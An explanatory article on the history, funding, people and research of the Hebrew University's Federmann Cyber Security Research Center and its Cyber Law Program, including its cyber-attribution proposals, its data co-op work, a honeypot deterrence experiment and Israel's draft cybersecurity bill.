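# The Federmann Cyber Security Research Center at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Its Cyber Law Program

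## How did the center and its Cyber Law Program come about, and who paid for them?

The Federmann Cyber Security Research Center is part of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's Rachel and Selim Benin School of Computer Science and Engineering, on the Edmond J. Safra Campus. Its computer scientists work on the security of networks and other large computer systems. Its legal arm, the Cyber Law Program, is based in the Faculty of Law. The program's scholars study how law applies to cyberspace, including cyber operations between states, privacy and online crime, and many now work on the governance of artificial intelligence.

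Computing seems to have come first. In Cybil Portal's *Federmann Cyber Security Center*, an entry in an online directory of organizations that work on cybersecurity, the center appears as a place where researchers and students can run experiments on a large network of switches and routers. Its topics include cryptography, secure network protocols, the recovery of large distributed systems, and "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. The lawyers come in near the end, and in the future tense: they "will be looking into" international law. (The entry uses the Federmann name, which the center took only after the lawyers had arrived, so the wording probably comes from an older description.)

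The Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's *About The Center* gives the lawyers' own reasons for being there. They argue that legislators and courts developed law mostly for physical acts inside a territory, and that online activity often fits neither condition. They also argue that because the university's computer scientists already lead in internet security, their colleagues in law should do the same for legal theory. A Hebrew paragraph on the same page distinguishes the two roles more clearly. The center as a whole exists to do basic and applied research and to develop technology for cyber defense, while the Cyber Law Program deals with the rules and institutions that protect society from risks arising in cyberspace.

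### The national scheme

The Hebrew University was one of several Israeli universities to set up a cyber center in those years, and the state helped fund most of these centers. From the early 2010s, the National Cyber Bureau, which was part of the Prime Minister's Office and later merged into the National Cyber Directorate, co-funded centers at Tel Aviv University, Ben-Gurion University, the Technion, Bar-Ilan University and the University of Haifa.

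Tel Aviv's center opened early and with the most ceremony. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu attended the launch, which Tel Aviv University (2014) announced that September, and the center was named after a private donor, Blavatnik, from the start. It was to manage a research fund starting at 10 million new Israeli shekels (NIS) a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *TAU establishes new center for Cyber Interdisciplinary research*. Bar-Ilan's center specializes in applied cryptography, and the university describes it as part of "a national program" partly sponsored by the Bureau. The Technion's center followed in 2016, with a focus on what its head, Eli Biham, called the "lower layers of cyberspace", such as hardware and operating systems. According to the Technion, the Bureau's head, Eviatar Matania, said at the inauguration that the Bureau had approached the Technion before any other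 institution.

The state almost certainly paid for part of the work at the Hebrew University, too. The Cyber Law Program lists the Prime Minister's Office among its funders and partners, and the press named the office as a funder in 2017. What share the state paid, and for how many years, remains unknown.

### The Fraunhofer agreement and the university's own center

On 21 October 2015 the Hebrew University also signed a memorandum of understanding with the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology (Fraunhofer SIT), an applied research institute in Darmstadt, Germany. The two agreed to create a Fraunhofer Project Center for Cybersecurity in Jerusalem, housed in the Benin School, to work on internet security, critical infrastructure, industrial systems, cloud security and privacy. Volker Bouffier, the premier of the German state of Hesse, attended the signing, and the university's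 president, Menahem Ben-Sasson, linked the agreement to the fiftieth year of diplomatic relations between Israel and Germany.

CHFHU's *New Joint Israeli/German Center to Revolutionize Cybersecurity* (2015), a notice from one of the university's Friends organizations, prematurely announced all this as the launch of a center. The partners had only an agreement and two coordinators, Michael Schapira for the university and Haya Shulman for Fraunhofer SIT. The center formally opened three and a half years later, on 21 May 2019, at a ceremony that also opened a Fraunhofer center for drug discovery at the university, according to ATHENE's *German-Israeli Cooperation in Cybersecurity Research* (2019). Fraunhofer SIT's *Fraunhofer Innovation Platform for Cybersecurity at HUJI* gives the 2019 date as the foundation, and the project center has since taken the name in that title. Its main purpose is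 to give companies from both countries a place to do joint research and development.

The Fraunhofer project center is separate from the center that now carries the Federmann name. They are easy to confuse because both belong to the Benin School and work on cybersecurity, and some of the same people have been connected with both. Danny Dolev, for example, headed the university's own center in 2017 and spoke for the Benin School, as its chair, when the Fraunhofer center opened.

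Press reports have added to the confusion over names. In late 2017 the university's center and Fraunhofer SIT started an accelerator, a short training program for German and Israeli teams with ideas for cybersecurity products. The Times of Israel's *German-Israel program seeks to boost cybersecurity ecosystem* correctly named the two founders, but said they had launched the Fraunhofer Project Center in 2015 "as part of the Hebrew University's Cybersecurity Innovation Center". Israel21c's *Germany and Israel team up for cybersecurity accelerator* is clearer. It identifies the university's Cyber Security Research Center, headed by Dolev, as Fraunhofer's partner in the accelerator, and says the university and Fraunhofer had created the project center together two years earlier.

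The confusion matters because the usual founding date for the university's own center, 2015, comes from an article by Shoshanna Solomon of The Times of Israel. She wrote that the university's "international cybersecurity center" dated from that year and named Fraunhofer SIT as one of its three funders. Both details fit the Fraunhofer project center at least as well, and the Fraunhofer memorandum also dates from 2015, so the date may belong to that center instead. But it may also be right, since 2015 falls between the openings of the centers at Tel Aviv and the Technion, when the Bureau was setting up centers of this kind. Without a founding document, 2015 is only the probable date. The center certainly existed by the start of 2017, when it took on its lawyers.

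### The legal team and the NIS 5 million

Solomon's article is also the main source for how the Cyber Law Program began. The Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's newsroom page lists it as "Hebrew U sets up team to tackle complex world of cyber-law", dated 4 January 2017. The Hebrew University had put together a team of 12 researchers, most of them its own, under Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and former dean of the law faculty. Engineers and other experts were to join them. The team was to draft legal frameworks for cyberspace that Israel could adopt and other countries could adapt. Shany told Solomon that some centers in the United States did similar work, but none across so wide a range of subjects.

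The program began as a two-year project, which Shany hoped to extend by three years. Even with the extension, it would have ended around the beginning of 2022. It has continued well past that date, and its website was still getting updates in May 2026.

Solomon reported that the center "received an NIS 5 million ($1.3 million) grant for the task", and that the university, Fraunhofer SIT and the Prime Minister's Office funded the center jointly. It is unclear whether "the task" meant the work of the whole center or that of its legal team. The preceding sentence in the article describes the center's general purpose of advancing cybersecurity research, but the article as a whole is about the legal team.

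NIS 5 million looks small for the budget of a whole cyber center. It is half of what Tel Aviv's research fund had for a single year, and it would have had to cover the computer scientists and their test network as well as the legal team. This suggests that the money was for the legal team alone, but only weakly, because the NIS 5 million could have been one grant among several or one funder's share. Solomon did not report which of the three funders gave it.

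Fraunhofer SIT is the odd one out among the three. It is an institute for applied computer security, with no evident reason to pay for research on international law, and it does not appear in the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's *Funders and Partners*, which is the Cyber Law Program's own list. That list has five names:

- the Prime Minister's Office, through what the list calls the Israeli National Cyber Initiative
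- the European Research Council, which funds basic research for the European Union, under the EU's Horizon 2020 program
- the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank in Jerusalem
- the Sacher Institute for Legislative Research and Comparative Law
- the Benin School

The list does not separate funders from partners, so it doesn't show clearly who paid. The European Research Council certainly did, because it funds a research group on digital human rights that Shany leads. The center is based at the Benin School, which may be listed as a partner. The Israel Democracy Institute could also be mostly a collaborator, since Shany is a fellow there and it has hosted at least one of the program's events.

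That event, on 25 November 2018, also shows how close the program was to the state. The National Cyber Directorate, which had absorbed one of the program's funders, held a conference with the program and two policy institutes on a draft cybersecurity law about the Directorate's own powers. This does not seem to have made Shany especially deferential. He titled a blog post on the bill "Israel's Version of Moving Fast and Breaking Things", according to the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's *People*.

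### The Federmann gift

The Federmann family is not on the list of funders and partners, although the center bears its name. A separate page on the center's site has the words "The Federmann Family" but doesn't give the amount, date or purpose of any donation. Neither the university nor the family appears to have published those details elsewhere.

The family's best-known member is Michael Federmann, an Israeli billionaire who earned two degrees at the Hebrew University. He chairs Dan Hotels, a chain that grew out of a Tel Aviv boarding house his father and uncle bought in 1947 and that now includes the King David Hotel in Jerusalem. He also chairs Elbit Systems, a major Israeli defense company that makes military electronics and drones, so part of the family's fortune comes from defense.

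Federmann was also chairman of Hebrew University's Board of Governors in 2015, according to the university's magazine, Hebrew University's *Scopus* (2015). That was the year of the Fraunhofer memorandum and, according to press reports, of the center's founding. It is not on record whether he had any part in either. By 2020, Daniel Schlessinger was chairman and Federmann was an honorary chair, according to Hebrew University's *Scopus Magazine* (2020).

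The change of name is easier to date than the gift. Documents from the time are better evidence than the center's website, which now shows the Federmann name at the top of every page, including pages about events before the change. The program for the November 2018 conference, Israel National Cyber Directorate's *The Challenges of Cyber Security Legislation* (2018), uses the name "Cyber Security Research Center (H-CSRCL)", without "Federmann". By 2020 the new name was in use abroad. *The Laws of War in Cyberspace*, which the university's Canadian Friends (CFHU) used to introduce a recorded talk by Shany, places him at the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center.

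The best guess for the date of the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's dedication is Wednesday 13 November 2019. The center's *Galleries* has a picture captioned "Dedication of The Federmann Cyber Security Research Center". The albums run from newest to oldest, which places the dedication between a workshop on encryption on 23 September 2019 and a panel at an art festival. The panel is almost certainly the event the center held at the Tower of David Museum on 27 November. The center's calendar lists an evening event in the Benin School's auditorium on 13 November, which would be a natural time and place for a dedication. The university could have agreed the gift, or started using the name, some months earlier.

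If the gift came with the name, it arrived about four years after the center's supposed founding and nearly three years after the legal team's launch, too late to have been the seed money for either. It might have kept the work going after the first grants ran out, but no published source confirms that.

Other parts of the university also carry the family's name, so searching for "the Federmann Center" can be misleading. Two of these are the Federmann Center for the Study of Rationality, an interdisciplinary institute known for its work on game theory, and the Federmann School of Public Policy. Both are separate from the cyber center but share some people with it. Katrina Ligett, a computer scientist who works on data privacy and algorithmic fairness, is academic director of the rationality center and an affiliate of the cyber center. David Levi-Faur, a scholar of regulation, is a professor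 at the School of Public Policy and has done research for the Cyber Law Program on insurance companies as regulators of cybersecurity.

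## How is the center organized, and who runs it?

The center is split between the Faculty of Law on Mount Scopus and the Benin School across the city, and each half has its own director.

David Hay, an associate professor at the Benin School, directs the center as a whole. Danny Dolev headed it in 2017, and it is unclear when Hay took over. Hay's field is computer networks, which fits the center's test network. He finished his doctorate at the Technion in 2007, writing on the design of switches, the devices that pass data between machines on a network. Cybil Portal also lists two kinds of attack detection: using machine learning to pick out suspicious behavior, and searching for threats hidden in harmless-looking files.

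Michael Ben-Or, another computer scientist, is the only steering committee member named in the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's *Administration*. The center does not publish the committee's decisions.

Yuval Shany directs the Cyber Law Program. The program's Hebrew description lists its fields as international law, regulation, criminology, human rights and private law. Its faculty include David Weisburd, a leading criminologist, and Einat Albin, a labor lawyer who studies employees' privacy. Others specialize in communication and international relations, which the description does not list.

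Gadi Perl is the research coordinator. He has a doctorate from the law faculty on the regulation of AI, and until 2022 he was a senior investigator at the Israeli Competition Authority, in charge of gathering its digital evidence. Keren Osadon handles administration. Her title is "Research Centers Administrator", so she probably administers other centers too.

The program also used to have a research director. Tamar Berenblum, a criminologist who studies cybercrime, held the post, and Tal Mimran, an international lawyer, seems to have followed her. Neither's exact dates are public. Berenblum taught in the program's legal clinic in 2019–20, which suggests roughly when she was director. Mimran held the post at some point after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, since a biography from his time as research director, Three Generations of Digital Human Rights' *Tal Mimran*, also discusses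 Microsoft's role in that war. The Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's *Tal Mimran* gives the dates "2014-2024" after the name of a second post, at the university's International Law Forum. The dates probably apply only to that post, because the Cyber Law Program did not exist in 2014. The center no longer lists a research director, and Perl may have taken on the work.

### Shany's career

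Shany studied law at the Hebrew University and New York University, and received his doctorate from the University of London in 2001. Much of his earlier work was on international courts, and in 2008 he won a European Research Council grant to study how effective they are. He was dean of the law faculty from 2012 to 2016, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Prof. Yuval Shany*. From 2013 to 2020 he sat on the United Nations Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors how states carry out the main treaty on civil and political rights, and he chaired it in 2018 and 2019. He was the Israel Democracy Institute's vice-president of research from 2018 to 2022, so he ran the program alongside other senior posts for much of its early years. He now holds the Hersch Lauterpacht Chair in International Law, and since 2024 he has been a fellow of the Ethics in AI Institute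 at Oxford.

### The members and their links to the state

The Federmann Cyber Security Research Center publishes biographies of about 40 people, a few of whom have left. It sorts them into faculty, research associates, research fellows, visiting scholars and an advisory board, but doesn't define these categories. For many members, the center is a second affiliation. Faculty are mostly professors at the Hebrew University. Research fellows seem to be mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, though Mimran, who now teaches at Zefat Academic College, is still one. Thibault Moulin, a research associate, has a permanent post at the Catholic University of Lyon. Deborah Housen-Couriel, an advisory board member, has her own law practice in cybersecurity and outer space law.

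Quite a few of them came from the parts of the Israeli state that conduct or regulate cyber operations:

- Dan Efrony was the army's chief lawyer, the Military Advocate General, from 2011 to 2015. He set up the process for giving legal advice to army units active in cyberspace.
- Ron Shamir spent 24 years in the Israeli Security Agency, the domestic security service. He built its first cyber department and later headed its technology division.
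- Vered Zlaikha advised the army on the law of technology and cybersecurity, then headed international cyber policy at the National Cyber Directorate. She represented Israel in UN talks on cybersecurity.
- Cedric Sabbah advised the Directorate from the Justice Ministry and led negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention. Since April 2025 he has led AI governance at Israel's National Digital Agency.

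These were senior jobs, beyond the military service that is compulsory for most Jewish Israelis. Some members still work for the government, including Sabbah and Amit Sheniak, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the Ministry of Defense. The program gains people who know how officials decide such questions, often from classified work that outside academics never see. It also risks studying rules that its own members helped write or will have to defend, and the center does not seem to publish a policy on conflicts of interest. Most of the professors have no such government background, though, and Shany examined governments from the outside during his years on the UN committee.

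### The clinic

The program's legal clinic, the Clinic on Human Rights in Cyberspace, is less closely tied to the state and has sometimes challenged it. Law students there work on real cases under a lawyer's supervision. The program set up the clinic with the law faculty's Clinical Legal Education Center. Dana Yaffe, a former Justice Ministry lawyer, founded it, with Shany and Berenblum as academic advisers.

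The Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's *Clinic on Human Rights in Cyberspace* sets out four projects for the clinic's first year. Students would represent victims of online incitement, typically from minority groups, and minors harmed by sexual content online. They would also study what social media companies owe to people harmed on their platforms, and teach the public about its rights. In practice, the clinic offered help both to people whose speech had been unlawfully restricted and to people harmed by other users' posts. Google, which owns YouTube, paid part of the costs. This is slightly awkward for a clinic that studies the liability of platforms, but there is no sign that the funding influenced the choice of cases.

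The Hebrew University's syllabus *Clinic on Human Rights in Cyberspace* (2019) describes a year-long, six-credit course taught by Yaffe and Berenblum. Casework made up 70% of the grade. The classes covered privacy, online anonymity and sex offenses, and already included a session on AI and human rights.

It is less clear who runs the clinic today. The center still lists Yaffe as its clinical director. But the Clinical Legal Education Center's *Adv. Dana Yaffe* lists her as director of the International Human Rights Clinic, "which includes a section on human rights in cyberspace", and the education center's staff list has no separate director for the cyberspace clinic. The cyberspace clinic may have merged into the international clinic by 2020–21, when the Hebrew University (2021) reported digital human rights as part of the international clinic's work. The old name is still in use, so the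 clinic probably survives as a section of the larger one. Yaël Ronen, an international lawyer, is the academic instructor for both.

The clinic's recent cases are mostly about sexual abuse. Steigman (2026), in *Defending Rights in the Digital Age*, describes three of them for the university's British donors, so they may not be typical:

- An unknown person had posted sexual propositions in a young woman's name, with her photograph and phone number. The police closed her complaint because they could not identify the offender. The clinic appealed and got identifying details from the website, and an NGO's investigation then helped to find two suspects. The police will now interview her again.
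- A young Bedouin woman had endured two years of harassment on Facebook and Instagram. A court ordered Meta, which owns both, to disclose basic information about the accounts involved.
- A man had persuaded a girl to send him an intimate photograph, then spread it in Telegram groups with her name and contact details. The clinic won her a settlement of NIS 50,000, and is still pursuing other distributors and the groups' administrators.

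In the first two cases, the law already prohibited the abuse, but the victims had no way to find out who was behind an account. That problem is partly technical, so a center with both lawyers and computer scientists ought to have an advantage in working on it.

### Do the two halves work together?

Only three of the 21 projects in the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's *Current Research* pair computer scientists with legal scholars: I-SCAPE, Data Co-ops and a project on hate speech. That is a low share for the cyber law program, which presents joint work as its purpose and describes its methods as "truly inter-disciplinary". The other 18 projects have authors from law, criminology and neighboring fields, and six of those have a single author. The list is the law program's own, so it leaves out whatever the computer scientists do by themselves. It also undercounts technical work a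 little, since some of the criminologists run experiments and build computer models.

I-SCAPE is about attribution, which means establishing who carried out a cyber operation and whether a state is legally responsible for it. It was written by Yahli Shereshevsky, an international lawyer, Michael Schapira, the computer scientist who coordinated the Fraunhofer agreement, and Nimrod Karin of New York University. According to an abstract from the center, apparently by Karin, a state that suffers a cyberattack may sometimes retaliate by breaking its obligations to another state, but only if it can attribute the attack to that state. International law has several grounds for attribution but gives very little guidance on how to prove any of them in a particular case.

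Shereshevsky, Schapira and Karin, in *Introducing I-SCAPE and Illuminating Cyberspace*, propose a monitoring system to supply the proof. Sensors, which they call "lampposts", would watch small areas of internet traffic, at first from public infrastructure and later through apps and browser add-ons on people's own devices. Control centers, or "observatories", would direct the sensors and analyze what they collect. The work would have three steps:

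1. *Detect.* The system looks for abnormal traffic and separates malice from mere malfunction.
2. *Diagnose.* It gathers evidence on the target, the effects, the tools and the route of the attack, estimates where the attack came from, and asks whether anyone could have done it without a state's support. This step also includes a first judgment on whether the operation broke international law.
3. *Designate.* Where the evidence allows, it draws up a reasoned claim against a particular state, with likely counterarguments and remaining doubts.

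Computer science provides the sensors and traffic analysis. Law determines which facts are worth collecting, since evidence of where an attack came from is of limited use unless it also bears on a state's responsibility. The authors reject a neat division of labor between the two fields. In the second step, for example, the question of state support is both technical and legal.

The proposal leaves the hardest parts open, however. Attackers routinely route their traffic through other people's machines, so its apparent origin can mislead. Sensors on private devices would also amount to a surveillance network, and the outline doesn't address privacy or who would run the observatories. Governments might not accept the results either. According to the outline, Western governments and their adversaries alike show little interest in a real solution. No prototype or full paper seems to have followed.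 *The Prospects for an International Attribution Mechanism for Cyber Operations*, from a separate project, addresses the same problem, and Shany and his five coauthors, including Schmitt, all came from the legal side.

*Data Co-ops*, by Katrina Ligett, Kobbi Nissim and Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, argues that online platforms take people's data without giving them much say or fair payment. It proposes a cooperative that would control access to its members' data, run computations on it and bargain with platforms over its use. The theory is that a large group might have leverage that a single user lacks. Ligett and Nissim are computer scientists at the Hebrew University and Georgetown University, respectively. Nissim is one of the inventors of differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what a statistical result can reveal about any one person. Gordon-Tapiero has a doctorate in law and is a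 postdoctoral fellow at the Benin School.

Three workshops on data co-ops took place in 2019, two at Georgetown and the last in Jerusalem on 22 December. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for two of them, according to Georgetown's Ethics Lab. The Federmann Cyber Security Research Center's *Data Co-Ops Workshop* lists 33 participants for the Jerusalem meeting, including three from Israel's Ministry of Health, and summarizes the talks. Aviv Zohar, a computer scientist, explained zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A borrower might use one to show a lender that he is creditworthy while keeping his financial records private.

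Nicolo Zingales, a legal scholar, spoke about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which lets people move their data to another service and have a non-profit body bring complaints for them. A co-op would need both powers. But the right to move data may not cover what a platform has inferred about a person, and a platform can refuse where other people's rights are at stake. Social media data is nearly always about other people too, so Zingales thought the data a co-op got from these platforms might be almost worthless. A co-op could therefore have excellent cryptography and hardly any data to use it on, a problem neither discipline would easily have found alone.

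Gordon-Tapiero, Wood and Ligett (2023), in *The Case for Establishing a Collective Perspective to Address the Harms*, argue that giving individuals more control over their own data will not stop the harms of personalized content. For example, a woman who never sees a job advertisement cannot know that the platform showed it mainly to men. Detecting the discrimination requires comparing what many users see, which only the platform can do at present. The paper proposes that the law give a third party a continuing view of what platforms know about a large, representative group of people and what they show them, with technical measures to protect those people's privacy.

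Gordon-Tapiero, Ligett and Nissim took the collaboration to a different question in *On the Rival Nature of Data* (2025). If people are to keep a fixed level of privacy, each use of their data leaves less room for other uses, even though economists usually call data "non-rival" because one person's use leaves just as much for the next. In differential privacy, a number written ε limits how far one person's data can shift the odds of any result. These limits add up, so two uses with limits ε₁ and ε₂ can together reveal as much as ε₁ + ε₂ allows. Regulators who approve uses one at a time could overlook the total privacy loss.

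Other researchers built on Ligett and Nissim's work in *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022), which proposes a co-op that gives its members software and technical support. Ligett and Nissim now belong to a research group on data co-ops. Its five leaders are three computer scientists, a legal researcher and a philosopher, according to the Data Co-Op Lab's *About Us*. The group still describes data co-ops as something it proposes to design, and there is no sign that it has a working one.

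How much credit the center deserves for this is debatable. It hosted one workshop, Shany helped organize it, and Gordon-Tapiero is one of the center's research fellows. But Georgetown hosted the other two workshops, and Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues mainly thank the Simons Foundation and the Israel Science Foundation for funding the 2023 article. Ligett and Nissim would probably have pursued the idea without the center, though perhaps with less attention to law.

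Joint appointments are a second way of combining the fields, and they outlast any single project. Noam Kolt, who works on AI governance, is an assistant professor in both the Faculty of Law and the School of Computer Science and Engineering. Ido Sivan-Sevilla splits his post between computer science and the School of Public Policy. He has a computer science degree and a doctorate in public policy, has held technical cybersecurity jobs in the Prime Minister's Office and the air force, and now builds software tools to gather evidence for technology policy. The university created these posts, and the center may have had little to do with them. But they put people who can do both kinds of work inside the Benin School, whereas in 2017 the lawyers there were mostly visitors from another campus.

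## What has the Cyber Law Program studied in cybersecurity?

Law made for physical acts inside a territory is especially poorly suited to cyber operations between states. The attacker is usually abroad and may hide behind a private group or plant false clues about who is responsible. The harm can also be hard to classify. An operation that shuts down a country's banks for a week may destroy nothing physical, and it is unclear whether the rules on the use of force cover it, because states wrote those rules with bombs and armies in mind.

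The plan of January 2017 divided the twelve researchers into three groups, as Solomon reported:

- The international lawyers would ask whether the law of armed conflict can apply to cyber warfare and, if it can't, which rules should, including human rights rules.
- The privacy and intellectual property group would ask who owns and answers for information that moves between countries and sits in the cloud, and who holds the rights to an idea that people create online.
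- The third group would profile cybercriminals and look for ways to deter them.

Shany did not expect a global treaty to settle these questions within the project's two years or soon after, because there were "too many players and interests involved". He thought rules would develop one sector at a time, partly through existing conventions. So far he has been mostly right. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime in December 2024, but it covers criminal offenses and the sharing of evidence, and does not cover states' operations against each other.

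The program has developed the three groups' subjects unevenly. Criminologists lead about a third of the projects on its research list, and research on privacy led to the work on data co-ops. No project on the list has intellectual property in its title. The international lawyers took their subject furthest, with two linked studies of how states behave when attacked.

### Do states follow the Tallinn Manual?

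Without a treaty, much depends on how existing law applies online. The best-known account of this is the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding statement by a group of experts. A NATO-affiliated center in Estonia sponsored the 2013 first edition, on cyber warfare, and the 2017 second edition, which also covers peacetime operations. Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College, a member of Shany's 2017 team, edited both. States, not experts, make international law, either by signing treaties or by following a practice because they believe the law requires it.

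In *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, Efrony and Shany (2018) studied eleven cyber operations that took place after the first edition of the Tallinn Manual to judge whether states accepted the manual's rules. They found it unclear whether states were ready to do so, and that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty at all. Their one hopeful finding was that states increasingly need to respond to attacks together, which might make a shared set of rules more attractive.

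The attack on Sony Pictures in November 2014, which falls in the period they studied, illustrates the problem. Hackers wiped thousands of the company's computers and published its emails, apparently to stop the release of a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea within a month. The United States had at least one plausible legal claim, since the Tallinn experts held that a state can violate another's sovereignty by permanently disabling computers there. But President Barack Obama called the attack "cyber-vandalism", promised a proportional response and imposed sanctions, without saying which rule of international law North Korea had broken.

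Shany and Schmitt (2020), in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*, collect several explanations for why a government that is the victim of a cyber operation might keep quiet about the law. It may be embarrassed, or may not want to reveal what its defenses can and cannot detect. It may fear that the public will demand retaliation. It may hesitate to say exactly what the law prohibits, since the same limits would bind its own hackers. Some governments also trust deterrence more than law.

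How much this counts against the manual is debatable. The fuller rules on peacetime operations came out only in 2017, so silence in the earlier cases is weak evidence that states rejected them. A manual could also be useful even if no government cited it. Shany and Schmitt also suggest that the two editions may have helped most by showing where experts disagreed, so that states knew which questions needed their attention.

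In *Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, a reply in a symposium on the article, Boer grants only that asking whether states use the manual makes sense "at first sight". ("Lex lata" is the law as it stands, not as someone would like it to be.) Her essay opens with a quotation about fixing June 2012 as the date on which to ask what the law was. If the manual describes the law only as of that date, a state that later departs from it might be changing the law rather than ignoring it, and counting which states follow the rules would not distinguish between the two.

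States have also become more open about their views. In 2020 Shany and Schmitt named the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands and Australia as notable examples of states that had set out theirs. Many more have done so since, as have the African Union and the European Union. But publishing a general position is easier for a government than accusing another state of breaking a particular rule.

### An international body to name the attacker

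Shany and Schmitt propose that another reason for the silence is that victims have no trusted way to prove who attacked them. Proof matters because a state breaks international law only if an act breaches one of its obligations and the law attributes that act to the state. In cyberspace, there are two main ways to attribute an operation to a state. Either an organ of the state, such as its army, carried it out, or a private group did so on the state's instructions or under its effective control. The second is especially hard to prove, because investigators may trace an attack to a hacker's machine through network data without learning who gave the orders.

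Their remedy is an international attribution mechanism, a multinational body of officials or private experts that would identify who carried out a hostile operation or was otherwise involved in it. The Atlantic Council, Microsoft and the RAND Corporation had already made similar proposals. The Dutch Foreign Ministry and the center funded a research project on whether such a body would be feasible and useful. Its researchers wrote papers on standards of proof, on private security companies as investigators, on weapons inspections as a model, and on how the EU and NATO make joint accusations. They then discussed the papers with policymakers in closed workshops.

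The Hague peace conference of 1899 set a precedent for the idea by providing for international commissions of inquiry, which states could use voluntarily to establish disputed facts. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* had sunk in Havana harbor, and war between Spain and the United States had followed. Fyodor Martens, the Russian diplomat who introduced the commissions, thought they could prevent inflammatory false reports and allow time for a settlement.

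The workshops showed that states with strong cyber capabilities had little interest in the body. These states can investigate themselves, retaliate with their own tools, call on allies and impose sanctions, and they think this gives them enough accountability and deterrence.

Shany and Schmitt answer that countries with weaker technology and fewer allies were more open to the idea, mainly as a way to "name and shame" their attackers, and that regional organizations might want it too. The EU set up a sanctions regime for cyberattacks in 2019, and an official finding of responsibility could give its sanctions a firmer legal and political basis.

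In *An International Attribution Mechanism*, Efrony argues that states stay silent or ambiguous to keep their freedom to act, but that nobody can build binding rules under those conditions. In his view, the lack of accountability then leads to more damaging operations, and even agreed rules would not be enough without some way to enforce them.

These answers are incomplete. A body without the cyber powers would probably lack their intelligence, which is often the best evidence available, and a small state that won a finding against a large one would still need someone to act on it. The workshops also cast some doubt on the idea that states stay silent mainly because they lack proof. In the Sony case, the United States named the culprit but made no legal accusation, although the states best able to gather proof should be the most willing to make one if proof were the main obstacle. Missing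 proof may better explain the silence of weaker states. In 2020 there was no concrete effort to set up a full mechanism, and none seems to exist today.

### An experiment on hackers

The criminologists studied deterrence at a much smaller scale. In *Examining the crime prevention claims of crime prevention through environmental design*, Fisher, Maimon and Berenblum (2021) tested whether ideas from town planning deter computer intruders. Planners try to discourage crime with clear boundaries, visible surveillance, good upkeep and controlled entrances. The researchers tested a digital version of each.

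The team put 100 "honeypots", computers that exist only to attract attackers, on the network of a Chinese university. Each rejected login attempts until the intruder had made a set number of guesses, more than 150, or had entered a common password. The team then randomly assigned the intruder to a control group or one of four test conditions. Between November 2015 and February 2016, the honeypots recorded 9,061 break-ins from 3,268 internet addresses, about 85% of them in China. The averages below come from the paper's totals.

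| Condition | What the intruder met | Addresses | Sessions per address | Commands per address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing unusual | 594 | 3.03 | 1.67 |
| Territoriality | A banner naming the university as owner | 766 | 2.86 | 1.59 |
| Surveillance | A banner announcing monitoring, with a record of earlier activity | 561 | 2.77 | 1.52 |
| Place management | A banner saying an administrator looked after the machine | 737 | 2.45 | 1.12 |
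| Access control | A request for login details to gain more privileges | 610 | 2.80 | 1.54 |

The administrator banner worked best. Intruders who saw it opened about a fifth fewer sessions than the control group and typed about a third fewer commands. They were also less likely to come back, though that result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The surveillance banner reduced sessions and commands but had no clear effect on whether intruders came back. The other two conditions did not clearly reduce the number of commands.

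Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most research on crime prevention, where a safer street may differ from its neighbors in many other ways. But a joint test across all the conditions found no significant difference in sessions (p = 0.105). The paper also gives the observation period as 30 days in one place and 90 in another, while its start and end dates are 110 days apart. More seriously, one command, which downloads files from a server, made up over 90% of all the commands intruders entered. That looks like the work of automated scripts, whose behavior wouldn't depend on whether an administrator looks after the machine. As Fisher and colleagues acknowledge, honeypots record what intruders do but can't measure their beliefs or abilities. The experiment therefore offers some evidence about what might deter hackers but very little about who they are, which was the plan's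 other question.

It also began before the Cyber Law Program did. It is connected to the program through Berenblum, the program's former research director, who signed the paper as a member of the center.

Another of her projects was about the people hackers target. In *Security Vaccination Ransomware Experiment*, Rechavi, Berenblum and Leukfeldt say they believe that the effect of ordinary security training soon wears off because trainees suffer no harm. They proposed to "vaccinate" careless employees by showing them a fake ransomware screen and then locking them out of their files until the IT department restored access. They would compare security habits before and after the fake attack, both among these employees and among their colleagues. An employer might object to the lost work. The team does not seem to have published any results.

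### The cybersecurity bill

The program's main domestic policy subject has been cybersecurity legislation that Israel has still not passed. In June 2018 the government published a bill on the powers of the National Cyber Directorate, which was then mainly a policy body. In *A Game Changer?*, an editorial in the program's newsletter, Shany identified three parts of the bill. The first set out the Directorate's structure and some safeguards, including a privacy inspector. The second let the Directorate give security instructions to private businesses and, if necessary, seize or intervene in their computer systems, with a court order or, in urgent cases, without one. The third divided the job of setting standards between the Directorate and the existing regulators of fields such as banking and transportation.

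Shany thought the second part was by far the most controversial. He accepted that some coercion might be unavoidable because computer networks are interconnected, but he questioned whether the bill protected privacy well enough and balanced the competing interests properly.

The Israel National Cyber Directorate said in the invitation to the conference it held with the program that November that it would collect information about attacks and weaknesses, "and not people", and would have no power to investigate crimes. It pointed out that it had coordinated Israel's response to WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware outbreak. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Challenges of Cyber Security Legislation on the New Draft Cybersecurity Law*, the speakers included a lawyer from the US Department of Homeland Security, a member of the Dutch Cyber Security Council, the Directorate's head and its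 legal adviser. One session was entirely about privacy.

The 2018 bill, which privacy advocates and others opposed, stalled. In a memo that leaked in 2017, the Mossad, the Israel Security Agency (Shin Bet), the army and the Defense Ministry had already objected to the Directorate's growing powers.

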